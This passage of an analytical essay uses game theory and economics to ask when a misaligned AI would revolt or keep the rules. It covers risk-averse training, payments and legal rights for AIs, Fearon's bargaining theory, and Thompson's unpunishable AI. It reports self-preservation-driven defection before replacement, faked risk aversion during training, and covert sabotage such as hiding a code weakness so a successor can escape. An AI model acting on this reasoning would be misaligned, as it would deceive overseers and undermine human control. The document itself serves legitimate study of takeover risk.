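| Most of an industry | 30 | 30% | 55% | 35% |
| Much of the economy | 50 | 50% | 71% | 70% |

An AI that values every unit equally has no reason to rebel in the first two rows, but it has one by the time it runs most of an industry. An AI with square-root values keeps the rules in every row, though in the last row the margin is only one percentage point. If people had made the lawful path worth 40 units in the third row, neither AI would have rebelled there.

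Commercial success can improve an AI's chance of seizing power without making the lawful path more valuable to it. Since the developer keeps the income, a tenfold increase in sales might do nothing for the AI's own aim. The purchasing system can pursue its aim through its job only because its clients buy computing hardware anyway. If it wanted the world to have as many lighthouses as possible, its job would give it almost no way to get them. Commercial success would then make it more dangerous, because each promotion would improve its chance of a successful revolt while leaving the lawful path worth almost nothing.

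One way to make keeping the rules more attractive to AIs is to give them rights. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes legal personhood for superintelligent AIs, including ownership of their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of the computing power they need to exist. It argues that an AI would take over mainly because people can turn it off, so an AI whose existence was secure would find a violent takeover inefficient. The paper also argues that if an AI used its new freedom to prepare a takeover quietly, other AIs with rights would share people's interest in stopping it.

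This would work best on an AI that mainly wants to survive. The purchasing system wants data centres everywhere, and a guarantee of survival doesn't give it any. Letting it own property might, but that property could help pay for a revolt, and people would have given up the option of switching the system off. Preventing a revolt would then depend heavily on whether the other AIs really opposed it.

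Offering an AI more for keeping the rules deters revolt only up to a point. As the chance of a successful revolt approaches 100%, an AI that values every unit of resources equally will keep the rules only if doing so gets it at least as much as it would have left after winning. People would then have to offer it nearly everything, which has led some researchers to ask whether they could build AIs that want less.

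### How cheaply could people pay a risk-averse AI?

Forethought starts from the same calculation, in which people would have to offer more than half the universe to stop an AI that values all resources equally and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. People might not want to give up that much, the AI might not believe them, and if they did hand over that share, the AI could soon be able to seize the rest.

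Thornley and MacAskill propose training AIs to be *risk-averse in resources*, so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the last. Such an AI would take a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100. It could still want paperclips or anything else, since the training would change only how it gambled with the resources for getting them. Developers would still try to give it good aims, with risk aversion as a second line of defence in case they failed.

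They recommend a particular pattern called *constant absolute risk aversion*, under which the value of having *w* dollars is

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−α*w*)

The number α sets how risk-averse the AI is. The value it places on money never exceeds 1, however rich it gets. Suppose α is 0.01, a revolt has a 50% chance of winning a practically unlimited fortune, and failure leaves the AI with nothing. Suppose too that the AI sees only a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise. Revolt is worth 0.5, so an offer of *x* dollars is worth more when 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)) is greater than 0.5, which takes about $394. If the payment is spread over time and the AI discounts the future by 10% a year, that comes to roughly 10 cents a day.

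Developers wouldn't have to get α exactly right. With an α 10,000 times smaller, the necessary offer rises to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which Forethought thinks people could afford for superintelligent work. But an AI that was too risk-averse might steal $10 when it was almost sure to get away with it, rather than take a 51% chance of $394.

If a modest wage already gives a misaligned AI nearly all the value it can get, earning more lawfully adds hardly anything. Its choice then depends on whether it thinks people are more likely to pay it than it is to win. If it is certain of receiving resources worth $800, it should rebel only if its chance of success is above 99.97%. But if it puts the chance of payment at 60%, it should rebel once its chance of success goes above about 60%. Offering more money won't help in that case, so people would have to make their promise to pay more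 believable.

Thornley and MacAskill accept that this could fail if an extremely powerful AI is almost sure it would win. They hope to get enough help from weaker AIs first, for example by paying them to reveal their real aims or to do the research needed to align their successors. They also accept that paying a misaligned AI gives it resources, but they compare the payments to expensive wine that a dictator gives his generals. The generals already command the troops, so the wine adds little to their ability to stage a coup and may make them much less inclined to try.

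A risk-averse AI might worry that people are unpredictable and want control to make its future safer. Forethought calculates that slightly higher pay would outweigh this worry. The more serious doubt is whether an AI that learned to be cautious with small sums would still be cautious when it could take over the world. An ambitious AI could also fake risk aversion to get through training. Thornley and MacAskill hope that risk aversion is simple enough for an AI to learn before it is able to fake it.

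### Satisfying the wants an AI already has

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, an essay published in March 2026, starts with preferences that training may produce by accident. Developers could satisfy some of these with few resources. For example, an AI might care mostly about getting high scores. Developers could give it the top score for every task in which they didn't catch it undermining their control, plus a small bonus for good work. They wouldn't even have to use the score to update the model that customers use.

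The essay compares such wants to hunger. Hunger doesn't make anyone a bad person, but most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat. If people met an AI's wants, it would have little to gain from rebelling. If developers promise it 99% of what it wants in return for cooperating, and it is 90% sure they will keep that promise, it should rebel only if its chance of success is above about 89%.

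Developers would first have to find out what the AI wants. Redwood Research proposes offering it real choices between a guaranteed reward and a 99% chance of whatever inexpensive thing it most wants, and adjusting the guaranteed reward until the AI is roughly indifferent between the two. An early trial with Claude Opus 4.6 made little progress. In one of two attempts, the model reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more if it completed the task, and in the other it refused to choose. It generally denied having preferences, which might be true or might be what it thought the experimenter wanted to hear.

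The method is riskier if an AI has both modest and ambitious desires. Once developers satisfy its desire for high scores, it would still have something to lose if they caught it, but it may focus more on its desire for power, which they should fear most. The purchasing system is a simple example of this problem because its desire for ever more data centres is expensive to satisfy.

### Can developers train risk aversion?

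Developers have begun to test whether they can make models risk-averse. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used two Qwen models and two Gemma models, all openly available. They wrote short descriptions of a character who is cautious with money and other resources but still accepts good bets. They then gave one copy of a model a description and trained another copy to respond the same way without it.

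The team then gave the models gambles in a format that this training had not included. In one, an agent with $70,000 chooses between an 86% chance of winning $28,000 and a 78% chance of winning $890,000, and loses everything if the gamble fails. A sufficiently risk-averse agent chooses the first gamble. Training made the models substantially more likely to do the same, though the Gemma models adopted the character much more readily than the Qwen models.

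The researchers also disguised the gambles, for instance by placing them inside a longer piece of work or replacing the probabilities with words such as "likely". On these versions, the best-trained Qwen models made the risk-averse choice 90% and 95% of the time on average. Qwen models trained directly on the original kind of question did so only 46% to 57% of the time. For the Gemma models, training on the original questions worked as well or better, and the larger Gemma model became too cautious, turning down gambles it should have accepted.

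These results show that developers can change how much risk a model takes and that the change can carry over to unfamiliar questions. They are much weaker evidence about whether a model would revolt. The researchers label the risky option "rebel", but the models were choosing between imaginary sums of money, and a model trying to please its trainers could have given the same answers. Forethought reports that in earlier experiments, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. Those stakes were also hypothetical, and nobody can safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over.

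All four models that Dhoot and colleagues trained also became more inclined to choose a smaller reward now over a larger one later. An impatient AI has less reason to spend decades preparing a revolt. But Forethought wants to pay for some safety research years after an AI has done it, once people can judge its quality, and an impatient AI would find that offer much less attractive.

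## What could push a misaligned AI to break the rules early?

If the purchasing system expects a 20% chance of winning now and a 50% chance in ten years, it should wait. But waiting makes sense only while its position keeps improving. If it expects its developer to replace it next year, or a government to confiscate what it has gained, it may do better to defect openly now, even at poor odds. It might also defect because it and humans can't reach an agreement that both would prefer to a fight. Political scientists have long studied this problem in conflicts between states.

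### Why rivals usually settle

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asks what stops opponents from reaching an agreement instead of going to war. Fighting uses up resources, so however a war ends, both sides would have been better off agreeing to the same result beforehand.

In his example, two rivals have $100 to divide, and they keep the money if they can agree on a split. Either can start a war instead, which costs each side $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each of them on average, so both would prefer any split that gives each side between $31 and $69.

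In general, let *p* be A's chance of winning, and let *c*A and *c*B be what a war would cost each side, as shares of the prize. If neither side minds risk, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between

*p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B

The gap between these limits is the sum of the two costs, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. The terms also depend on the balance of power. If A's chance of winning rises to 90% and the costs stay the same, A will insist on at least $70, and B would rather accept nothing than fight. So a peaceful settlement can still be very bad for the weaker side.

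Fearon assumes that the prize can be divided and that neither side enjoys gambling. If both sides dislike risk, they can find a deal they both prefer to war even when war wastes no lives or resources, which is another reason to train AIs to be risk-averse. Barnett relies on research of this kind when he says that rational parties usually do better to compromise. The research supports him as long as nothing prevents the bargain, but Fearon thinks two things commonly do.

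### Could people and an AI agree on who would win?

Private information is one obstacle to a settlement. Suppose two rivals are competing for $100 and war would cost each of them $20. If each is certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no split can satisfy them both. Talks would also fail if each put its own chance of winning at 75%, because each would want at least $55. At 65% each would want only $45, so they could still settle.

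Fearon points out that two fully rational parties with the same information should arrive at the same estimate, even when a war is hard to predict. They disagree when each knows something the other doesn't and has a reason to hide it. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about both armies but couldn't use it to get a better deal, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

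In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's theory to AIs that have goals in conflict with ours, can anticipate what people will do, and are roughly as capable as humans. He leaves out much stronger AIs because they would lose very little by fighting us.

Goldstein thinks people would find it unusually hard to judge such an AI's chances of winning a war. Nobody knows how to convert a 90% score on a multiple-choice test into a probability of victory. The fighting might be over networks and data, where there is little history to learn from, and biological weapons might not harm software. Researchers also have little insight into how an AI will pursue its goals, and one that behaves predictably in tests may surprise them elsewhere.

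The AI might be just as uncertain, so Goldstein also gives reasons to expect the two sides to disagree. AIs may draw different conclusions than humans from the same evidence. Many people assume that AIs will always be docile, and would therefore put humanity's chance of winning at 100%. Both sides would also be tempted to bluff, and bluffs are harder to detect when neither side knows much about the other's strength.

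Suppose the purchasing system knows which factories would have to close without it, while its developer has a secret emergency switch. Each might therefore think it has a 75% chance of winning a conflict. If they shared this information, they might agree on the odds, but then the developer would start moving the factories to other software and the AI would look for a way around the switch.

A misaligned AI that is still hiding its aims would have to admit them before it could negotiate with people, and its developer might respond by retraining it. Opening negotiations is therefore much more dangerous for an AI than for a state, because states in a dispute usually already know who their rivals are.

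### Why might a promise not hold?

Even if both sides agree about who would win, they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. This is a *commitment problem*. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise to leave him alone.

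An advantage from striking first can leave an AI and its developer with no peaceful deal that satisfies both. Suppose they are dividing $100 and a fight would cost each of them $20. The AI has a 70% chance of winning if it strikes first, but only 20% if the developer does. Striking first is therefore worth an average of $50 to the AI and $60 to the developer, so no split of the $100 gives both enough to keep the peace. Fearon doubts that this advantage often causes war by itself. European leaders in July 1914 seem to have believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. An AI might depend on surprise much more than an army does, since people who see a revolt coming may be able to stop it by cutting the power.

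Changes in power create another commitment problem. Suppose people and the AI purchasing system have $100 to divide this year and another $100 next year. A war costs each side $10, and if they fight this year, the winner takes both years' money. The AI has a 20% chance of winning now and will have an 80% chance next year.

Next year, people would get only $10 on average from fighting, so the AI could offer them slightly more than that and keep almost $90. Even if it gives them the whole $100 this year, they can expect only about $110 from peace over the two years. They should attack now instead, which is worth $150 to them because they have an 80% chance of winning $200 and pay $10 for the war.

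Both sides could do better than this. War now is worth $30 to the AI, so it would prefer a deal that gave people $160 and left it $40. But under that deal the AI would have to leave people at least $60 next year, when it could take nearly all of that year's money, and nobody can hold it to that. In Fearon's account, the party losing power may attack even if it doesn't expect to be attacked later, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept.

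Goldstein expects AIs to be the rising power because developers will train them with more data and computing hardware, new abilities may appear suddenly, and AIs may help improve their successors. An AI that sees why people might attack could decide to strike first. He thinks sudden jumps in power are especially dangerous, because the two sides can keep adjusting their bargain if power shifts gradually.

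Some bargains change the balance of power between the two sides. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands from Finland, and the Finns refused partly because they thought Stalin would use the islands to press for more. Goldstein sees the same difficulty in asking an AI to accept an off switch, because once it agrees, it has less power to resist whatever people ask for next. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over things that seem impossible to divide, as the switch does, are really commitment problems. If an AI could rely on people to use the switch only in circumstances they had both agreed on, there would be plenty of room for compromise.

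Goldstein also worries that a war with AIs would escalate, because the two sides would lack the shared stopping points that limit wars between states. Armies sometimes spare each other's cities because both sides have cities to lose, and an AI may have none. This concern bears more on how destructive a war would be than on whether an AI would start one.

### The argument from haste

The situation is different if the purchasing system, rather than people, is losing power. One reply to Barnett's outline argued that this could easily happen. People hold most of the wealth and political power today. If they learn to make AIs reliably share their aims, they may keep it, because misaligned AIs will have no advantage over the AIs working for people. Powerful AIs could also help people make rapid progress on that problem. So if misaligned AIs gain a big edge, they may suspect it is temporary and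 must be used quickly.

The numbers from the two-year example also apply with the sides swapped. If the AI has an 80% chance of winning this year but will have only a 20% chance next year, fighting now is worth $150 to it, while peace is worth at most about $110. People might sincerely promise to treat it generously next year, but it has no way to make them keep that promise.

The reply also argued that the change might be violent, because it is hard to hand over a lot of power quickly by agreement, even logistically, and because an AI that wants the advantage of surprise can't spend months negotiating first. Another participant added that the argument works even if people don't get better at alignment, as long as today's AIs expect the next generation to have aims they dislike.

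Barnett at first rejected the argument because he thought it treated misaligned AIs as a single group opposing an alliance of people and aligned AIs. He expects many people, companies and AIs to compete without dividing clearly into two camps. That would make it harder for misaligned AIs to win, but an individual AI with a temporary advantage would still lose that advantage by waiting.

The participant who had raised the argument from haste also considered what would happen if AIs could own property but had no say in politics, and within a few years held more than 95% of all capital. He saw a serious risk that governments would tax or confiscate that wealth, since the people with the votes and the armies would own almost nothing. AIs that foresaw this would have a reason to act first. Giving them a political voice might prevent it, but governments might then have to abandon one person, one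 vote. He thought this would look more like an abrupt deal, which might not last, than a smooth continuation of today's institutions.

To go from 1% of all capital to 95% in five years, AIs would have to multiply their holdings by about four and a half every year, even if everyone else's stayed the same. Governments might well act long before AIs held 95%, and AIs might expect them to. The purchasing system owns nothing that could be confiscated, but its clients could cancel its permissions, and it might fear that just as much.

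Barnett conceded that this was a real problem, and said he found the other arguments for a sudden, violent takeover significantly weaker. He argued that institutions should be flexible, because if a system can't adapt when some of its members become more powerful, those who get a bad deal may see no alternative to a coup. He thought existing institutions were probably flexible enough. He also wasn't yet convinced that an AI's impending replacement would matter much, since the AI could try other things first, such as campaigning for its own rights.

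Flexible institutions would help most if power shifted over decades. A parliament can change tax laws in a year, but people have usually taken much longer to agree on who should vote. Flexibility could also give AIs less reason to trust their property rights, because a legislature that can easily grant those rights can also easily revoke them.

### How long does a model keep its place?

Developers replace their models often. Even GPT-4o's unusually long run as the default in ChatGPT lasted only 451 days, or about fifteen months.

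The purchasing system, by comparison, would have to wait ten years for its chance of winning to rise from 20% to 50%. If it values all resources equally and gets nothing once its developer retires it, it should wait only if it has at least a 40% chance of still being in place after ten years. That means its chance of being replaced in any one year must be below about 9%. GPT-4o's record suggests that the chance is much higher for a chatbot, though companies often keep other software for decades because changing it would interrupt production.

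Replacement also makes good behaviour worth less to an AI. The purchasing system might expect to gain 5 units out of 100 from many years of lawful work. If its developer plans to retire it next month, it can expect almost none of that, so even a small chance of a successful revolt may look better.

Some models near retirement would still have little reason to revolt. A model with a one in ten thousand chance of success gains very little by trying, and might do more for its aims by spending its last month choosing between equally good suppliers in ways that serve those aims. A model deployed only briefly also has little time to build up influence.

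But a model may not have to build up power itself. Clients usually give permissions to a product, and the developer can replace the model inside it. If clients let the purchasing service sign $1 million orders after ten years of use, the newest version can sign them on its first day. A version whose aims differ from those of its predecessor and successor would then have a lot of power and perhaps a year to use it. The argument from haste depends on that combination, and regular upgrades could produce it.

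### Would a like-minded successor make an AI patient?

An AI has much less reason to hurry if it expects its successors to share its aims. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, imagines a future model, GPT-6, that wants to create as many copies as possible of some odd data structure. Its developer's security is good enough that neither GPT-6 nor GPT-7 can ever escape, but GPT-8 will be able to.

GPT-6 gains from GPT-8's escape only if GPT-8 wants the same data structure as GPT-6 does. GPT-6 might try to ensure this by influencing how the developer trains GPT-7, and then hope that GPT-7 does the same for GPT-8. But Carlsmith points out that GPT-6 would need to know how to shape another model's goals and get an opportunity to do it while people were monitoring and retraining GPT-6. GPT-7 would then face the same difficulties.

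GPT-6's position would be easier if similar training happened to give all three models similar aims. It could then cooperate with its own retirement, like Bostrom's patient AI. But Carlsmith says GPT-6 might also work for GPT-8 in secret, for example by hiding a weakness in code that GPT-8 could later exploit to escape. So confidence in its successors might make an AI less likely to defect openly and more likely to defect covertly.

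If the purchasing system is replaced every 451 days, it will be replaced about eight times in ten years. To justify waiting for the 50% chance, it needs to be about 89% sure each time that the new version will keep its aim. If it is replaced every six months, it needs to be about 96% sure. A developer that used much the same training methods each time might unintentionally preserve the aim that reliably, but not if it was getting better at alignment, as we should expect if the argument from haste is right.

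How far ahead the AI looks also matters, since a model too impatient to plan its own escape wouldn't work toward a distant successor's escape either. Carlsmith adds that even a patient model might expect to gain little from a later revolt involving many AIs with different aims, because the others could exclude it from the benefits.

### Would legal rights remove the motive?

If AIs break the rules because they expect people to retire or rob them, people could try to offer them some protection against this. Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib propose this in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They describe a game in which humanity and a misaligned AI simultaneously choose whether to attack or ignore each other. Humanity attacks by shutting the AI down or forcibly retraining it, and the AI attacks by permanently disempowering humanity.

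The table shows their illustrative payoffs and those from a later variation in which people and the AI already depend heavily on each other's work.

| What happens | Original game: people / AI | Deep dependence: people / AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 500 / 500 |
| Only people attack | 5,000 / 0 | 2,000 / 0 |
| Only the AI attacks | 0 / 5,000 | 0 / 3,000 |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 / 3,000 | 4,000 / 4,000 |

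In the original game, each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other side does. Attacking gets it 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had stayed peaceful.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts and own property. Humans and AIs could then trade repeatedly, and whichever side attacked would lose all later trade. If that trade were worth more than 2,000 to each side, neither would gain by attacking a peaceful partner. Owning property might also make an AI less afraid of retirement. The purchasing system, for example, could pay for data centres that would keep running after its developer replaced it.

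An AI that trades with people can still fear that they will attack it. Under the game's payoffs for deep dependence, the AI should stay peaceful only if it puts the chance of an attack below two-thirds. Retraining counts as an attack in this game, so an AI that expects its developer to shut it down or retrain it within fifteen months may put that chance close to 100%. Trade rights would do little to keep such an AI peaceful unless the developer also changed how it retired models.

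Critics of AI rights object more generally that wherever the law draws the line, some AIs will want something it forbids. One critic imagines an AI that could double its wealth by secretly releasing a pandemic, with a 40% chance of being caught. If getting caught means losing everything, the AI's expected wealth is still 1.2 times what it has now, so an AI that values every unit of wealth equally would go ahead, but one that values wealth by its square root wouldn't. Defenders answer that most misaligned AIs would have more to lose than to gain from serious crimes, as long as they aren't much more capable than people. Their answer depends on people catching enough of these crimes.

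Goldstein suggests further measures, including citizenship for AIs, a democratic state for them, and limits on how fast their capabilities grow. Citizenship might ease the fear of expropriation, but Barnett's critic noted that it would disrupt voting by head count. Slower growth would make promises easier to keep and give each model longer before a better one replaced it. It would also give a misaligned AI more time to accumulate power lawfully.

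### Could people pay an AI to come forward?

A deal with a single AI would require much less than a new legal status. Thornley and MacAskill's proposal to pay weaker AIs for revealing their aims could work especially well on an AI that expects its developer to replace it, because that AI has little to lose by confessing. Suppose the purchasing system is due to retire next month and its successor doesn't share its aim. It has a 1% chance of winning 100 units by revolting, so revolt is worth 1 unit to it. If its developer promises it 2 units after it retires, and it thinks the chance of payment is 60%, confessing is worth 1.2 units.

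The developer would learn that its product was misaligned while the AI was still weak. In return, it could fund some harmless version of what the AI wanted, such as a supervised data centre. The amount needed would rise steeply with the AI's strength, though. With a 20% chance of winning, the same AI would want more than 33 units, so these deals suit early systems much better than later ones.

The main objection is that the AI has to confess before people pay. Once the developer has the information, it can retrain the AI or shut it down, and an AI that isn't a legal person can't sue. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, with people as the side that can't guarantee it will keep its promise. A developer might keep its word so that later AIs would trust it, but those AIs would have to learn of the payment and believe the record was real. Developers also test models with invented situations,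 so an AI might reasonably suspect that the offer was another test.

People could give the money to an independent trustee before the AI says anything. Then the AI would only have to trust the trustee and the courts that supervise it, provided the AI could check that both existed.

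## Would an AI that nobody can punish go on keeping the rules?

Bargains between people and an AI usually depend on someone who can punish whichever side breaks them. A very powerful AI might be beyond punishment. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (revised June 2026), the economist Henry Thompson asks what such an AI would do.

Thompson imagines an AI far more capable than any person. It wants paperclips, gives no weight to human welfare, and needs zinc that people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson starts with people who can punish theft, then weakens their position step by step until the AI is too strong to punish and has no stake in their future.

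### When is a punishment worth carrying out?

In the first case, people still have a government that can punish the AI. If the AI steals the zinc, they can let it keep the zinc and lose an amount *H*, or they can take it back, punish the AI, and lose *C*. The punishment might be a fine, a limit on the AI's electricity or computing power, or the loss of a deposit it had put up as a guarantee. The AI would most like to steal and get away with it, but it would rather trade than be punished.

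People will punish the theft if *C* is less than *H*. The AI can work this out in advance, which makes the sanction credible. Suppose the purchasing system could divert $5 million of a client's money to a data centre. If recovering the money and punishing the system would cost $1 million, the client will do it, so the system leaves the money alone. If it would cost $8 million, the client is better off accepting the loss, so the system takes the money.

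A misaligned AI can therefore obey the law without caring about people or the law. But Thompson notes that societies put up with some crime because stopping all of it would be too expensive, and he thinks they might put up with some theft by AIs for the same reason.

### How dependence weakens the threat

Thompson treats the cost of punishment as fixed, but commercial success is likely to raise it. A client whose purchasing staff have left can't dismiss the purchasing system without stopping production. If finding a replacement takes four weeks and each week without production costs $50 million, punishing the system costs $200 million. In Thompson's first game, the client would then tolerate a theft of $5 million, or even $150 million.

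The purchasing system can reach this position just by being very useful for a long time, without weapons or a decisive strategic advantage.

That game is played only once, but a real client would also consider future thefts. If the system takes $150 million every year, the client loses $1.5 billion in ten years and should pay the $200 million to get rid of it. Ignoring interest, a client that looks ten years ahead should tolerate losing no more than about $20 million a year. If thousands of clients are in the same position, the system could still take tens of billions of dollars a year, enough to build many data centres.

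Clients can also make punishing the AI less disruptive to their own business. A second supplier on standby might cut the interruption from four weeks to two days. A large deposit, held by a third party, would let clients punish theft without stopping production. Since the money would belong to the developer, losing it would deter the AI only if the developer was likely to respond by restricting or replacing the AI.

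### What if people can only move to a rival?

In Thompson's second case, the AI can evade or reverse anything a government does to it. But equally strong AIs control nearby areas, and people can move some of their production there. The game now repeats forever. Each year the AI can trade, take everything, or *skim*, which means taking little enough that people have no reason to leave. If it ever takes everything, they move to a rival that takes less.

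The AI gets *S* in the year it takes everything, *T* in a year when it skims, *s* in each year after people have left, and *E* in a year when it trades. Thompson assumes that *S* > *T* > *s* > *E*. Because *E* is the smallest, the AI never trades. It either skims or takes everything, and competition between AIs limits how much they steal. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

A client who can switch software suppliers overnight has much better protection than this. But the threat to leave gives little protection if every rival takes as much as the local AI, or if the AIs collude. It also doesn't protect anything people can't move, such as a mine.

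Barnett hopes competition will do more than this, because he expects the laws governing rival AIs to protect people too. Thompson's AIs compete for people's output but don't enforce people's rights. They might enforce them if they feared that robbing people would set a precedent for robbing each other, but they could also agree on laws that protected only AIs. In a discussion of *Comparative advantage and AI*, one participant pointed out that Americans bought large parts of the United States from native tribes, and another replied that this trade was very small compared with the theft.

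### When would a dominant AI take less than everything?

In the third case, people have no alternatives and so no moves left in the game, because one AI is much stronger than all the others or because the AIs have joined forces. The AI can trade with people, take everything they have, or tax them while leaving enough that they keep producing. Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting hold on a country has an "encompassing interest" in its output, because he can take more when his subjects produce more.

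Let δ be the AI's patience, a number between 0 and 1. A gain next year is worth δ times as much to the AI as the same gain this year. Taxing people for ever is worth *T*/(1 − δ), while taking everything now and whatever is left in later years is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). The AI therefore taxes people instead of stripping them if

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

Here *S* is the one-off gain from taking everything, *T* is the yearly tax, and *s* is what the AI gets each year after ruining people. The same condition determines whether an AI with rivals will skim.

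Suppose *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10. Taking everything gives the AI 60 more than the tax would this year, but 30 less in every later year. It will choose the tax if δ is at least 0.67. Even a rather impatient AI would meet that condition, because it allows a discount rate of up to 50% a year.

But if *s* is 35, the AI loses only 5 a year afterward by taking everything, and δ has to be at least 0.92. Once *s* is as large as *T*, the AI loses nothing by ruining people, so its patience won't protect them, however patient it is.

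| Yearly gain after ruin (*s*) | Loss in each later year from taking everything | Patience needed (δ) | Highest yearly discount rate at which the AI still taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0.60 | 67% |
| 10 | 30 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 25 | 15 | 0.80 | 25% |
| 35 | 5 | 0.92 | 8% |
| 39 | 1 | 0.98 | 1.7% |
| 40 or more | None | No amount is enough | None |

Thompson expects a dominant AI to be patient, because software can last indefinitely if it has backups. Developers replace commercial models after a short time, but a dominant AI no longer has to let its developer do so.

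He also warns that training AIs to be impatient could backfire. Impatience discourages an AI from preparing a revolt while people are still in control. But if an impatient AI became dominant anyway, perhaps because people kept giving it more authority, it would be the kind of AI most likely to take everything. Whether impatience makes people safer depends on how likely impatience is to stop the AI from becoming dominant.

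A dominant AI might want to limit its own power. If people expect to lose most of what they make, they won't invest much. Suppose they produce 100 units when the AI takes 40%, but would produce 200 if they could be sure it would take only 30%. The AI would then collect 60 units instead of 40. Thompson notes that rulers have accepted limits for this reason. But a king who broke his word to a parliament risked losing the money it granted him. An AI that nobody can punish would face no such risk, so it's hard to see why people would believe its promise.

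### Avoiding the worst outcome without any trade

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if the AI is impatient and people can neither punish it nor get away from it. He presents this as an optimistic result, but it is only slightly reassuring. Once sanctions stop being credible, the AI never pays people for anything, whether there are rival AIs or a single dominant one. It takes from them every year, though it takes less if it is patient.

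Thompson says the same reasoning applies if the AI enslaves people. A patient AI would avoid pointless cruelty and would give its slaves food, healthcare and education if that made them produce more over time, but its self-interest wouldn't stop it from keeping slaves.

An AI could collect a moderate tax without appearing to steal. Suppose the purchasing system handles $1 trillion of orders a year, and the standard contract adds a 1% charge for computing infrastructure. Clients who can't operate without the system will sign, and $10 billion a year will go to data centres. So an AI that nobody can punish might still have no need to defect openly, because people who depend on it would agree to terms they would once have refused.

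### Could people make an AI pay in advance?

Thompson's last case is an AI with no long-term stake. It gets only one chance to take from people, perhaps because many powerful AIs have insecure claims on the same zinc, so it gains nothing by leaving people enough to recover.

People can still decide how much to produce. If they expect the AI to steal any surplus, they can mine only the zinc they need for themselves. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, so if it wants more, it has to pay first and wait. Thompson takes the idea from the economist Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in late precolonial west central Africa.

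Let *E* now be the value to the AI of buying the zinc, and *I* the value of ignoring people and looking elsewhere. If β is how much it values a later delivery compared with an immediate one, it pays in advance when

β ≥ *I*/*E*

If people's zinc is worth 50 units to the AI, β must be at least 0.8 when the alternative is worth 40, and at least 0.98 when the alternative is worth 49. Once the AI has paid, people deliver because it would otherwise collect the debt from the little they own.

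Of the three cases without credible sanctions, this is the only one in which the AI trades. People don't need to organise a strike either, since a miner who expects to lose her surplus has no reason to dig it up. But this only works for things that don't exist yet, because people can't withhold land, sunlight or existing power stations by refusing to work.

The other possible outcome is that the AI ignores people, who in the model then live on what they make for themselves. A real AI might ignore them and still build over their farms. Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from people but causes great harm, for example through pollution, and suggests that people could pay it to stop. He says that the worse the harm, the more reason they would have to find a way to pay. But having more reason to pay would not make them able to, because an AI that needs nothing from people has no use for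 their money and can take their land if it wants it.

### Would the AI still need what people make?

Outside the first case, people are protected mainly because the AI wants their future output. Thompson assumes rather than derives that *T* is greater than *s*, so that the AI is worse off after ruining people. If machines can take over people's work, *s* includes what those machines produce using people's land and electricity, and it could easily be larger than the tax.

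Thompson's answer relies on *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. An AI might be better than people at mining zinc, but if it could spend that time designing spacecraft, it might leave the mining to them.

Yudkowsky attacks this argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He accepts the principle and illustrates it with two invented countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns without trading, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and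 Sylvania 45.

The example shows that Freedonia does better by trading with Sylvania than by leaving it alone, but not that trade is better than conquest. Trade saves Freedonia one hour, so if Sylvania's fields would save it two, it would gain more by taking the fields. Yudkowsky makes the same point about the European conquest of the Americas, where the inhabitants' labour wasn't necessarily worth more to the Europeans than their land. He adds that the arithmetic assumes everyone's labour continues to exist. Horses still had a comparative advantage in something after cars arrived, but it wasn't always worth enough to pay for their hay. According to *On comparative advantage and AGI*, the number of horses has fallen by about 40% worldwide since 1890, and by 90% in Europe.

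The optimistic reply is that people aren't like horses, which never owned anything. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people are far from perfect substitutes for AIs, so they can specialise and trade with them, and that people will control the wealth that automation creates. This is a good reply as long as people's property is secure, but an AI that nobody can punish doesn't have to respect that property. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* concludes that comparative advantage will make an AI trade with people who already have protective guarantees, but gives no extra security to people without them.

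### How much would people's work be worth?

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work, though some of it takes a lot of computing power. Nobody will pay a worker more than a computer would cost to do the same job. As computing power grows, machines take over everything that growth depends on, and wages' share of national income falls towards zero.

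People's work still has value in this economy, however. Restrepo finds that total wages end up at least as high as they were before such AI existed, because otherwise a group of workers could set up a zone without AI and live as they had before. So a dominant AI would still have wages to tax.

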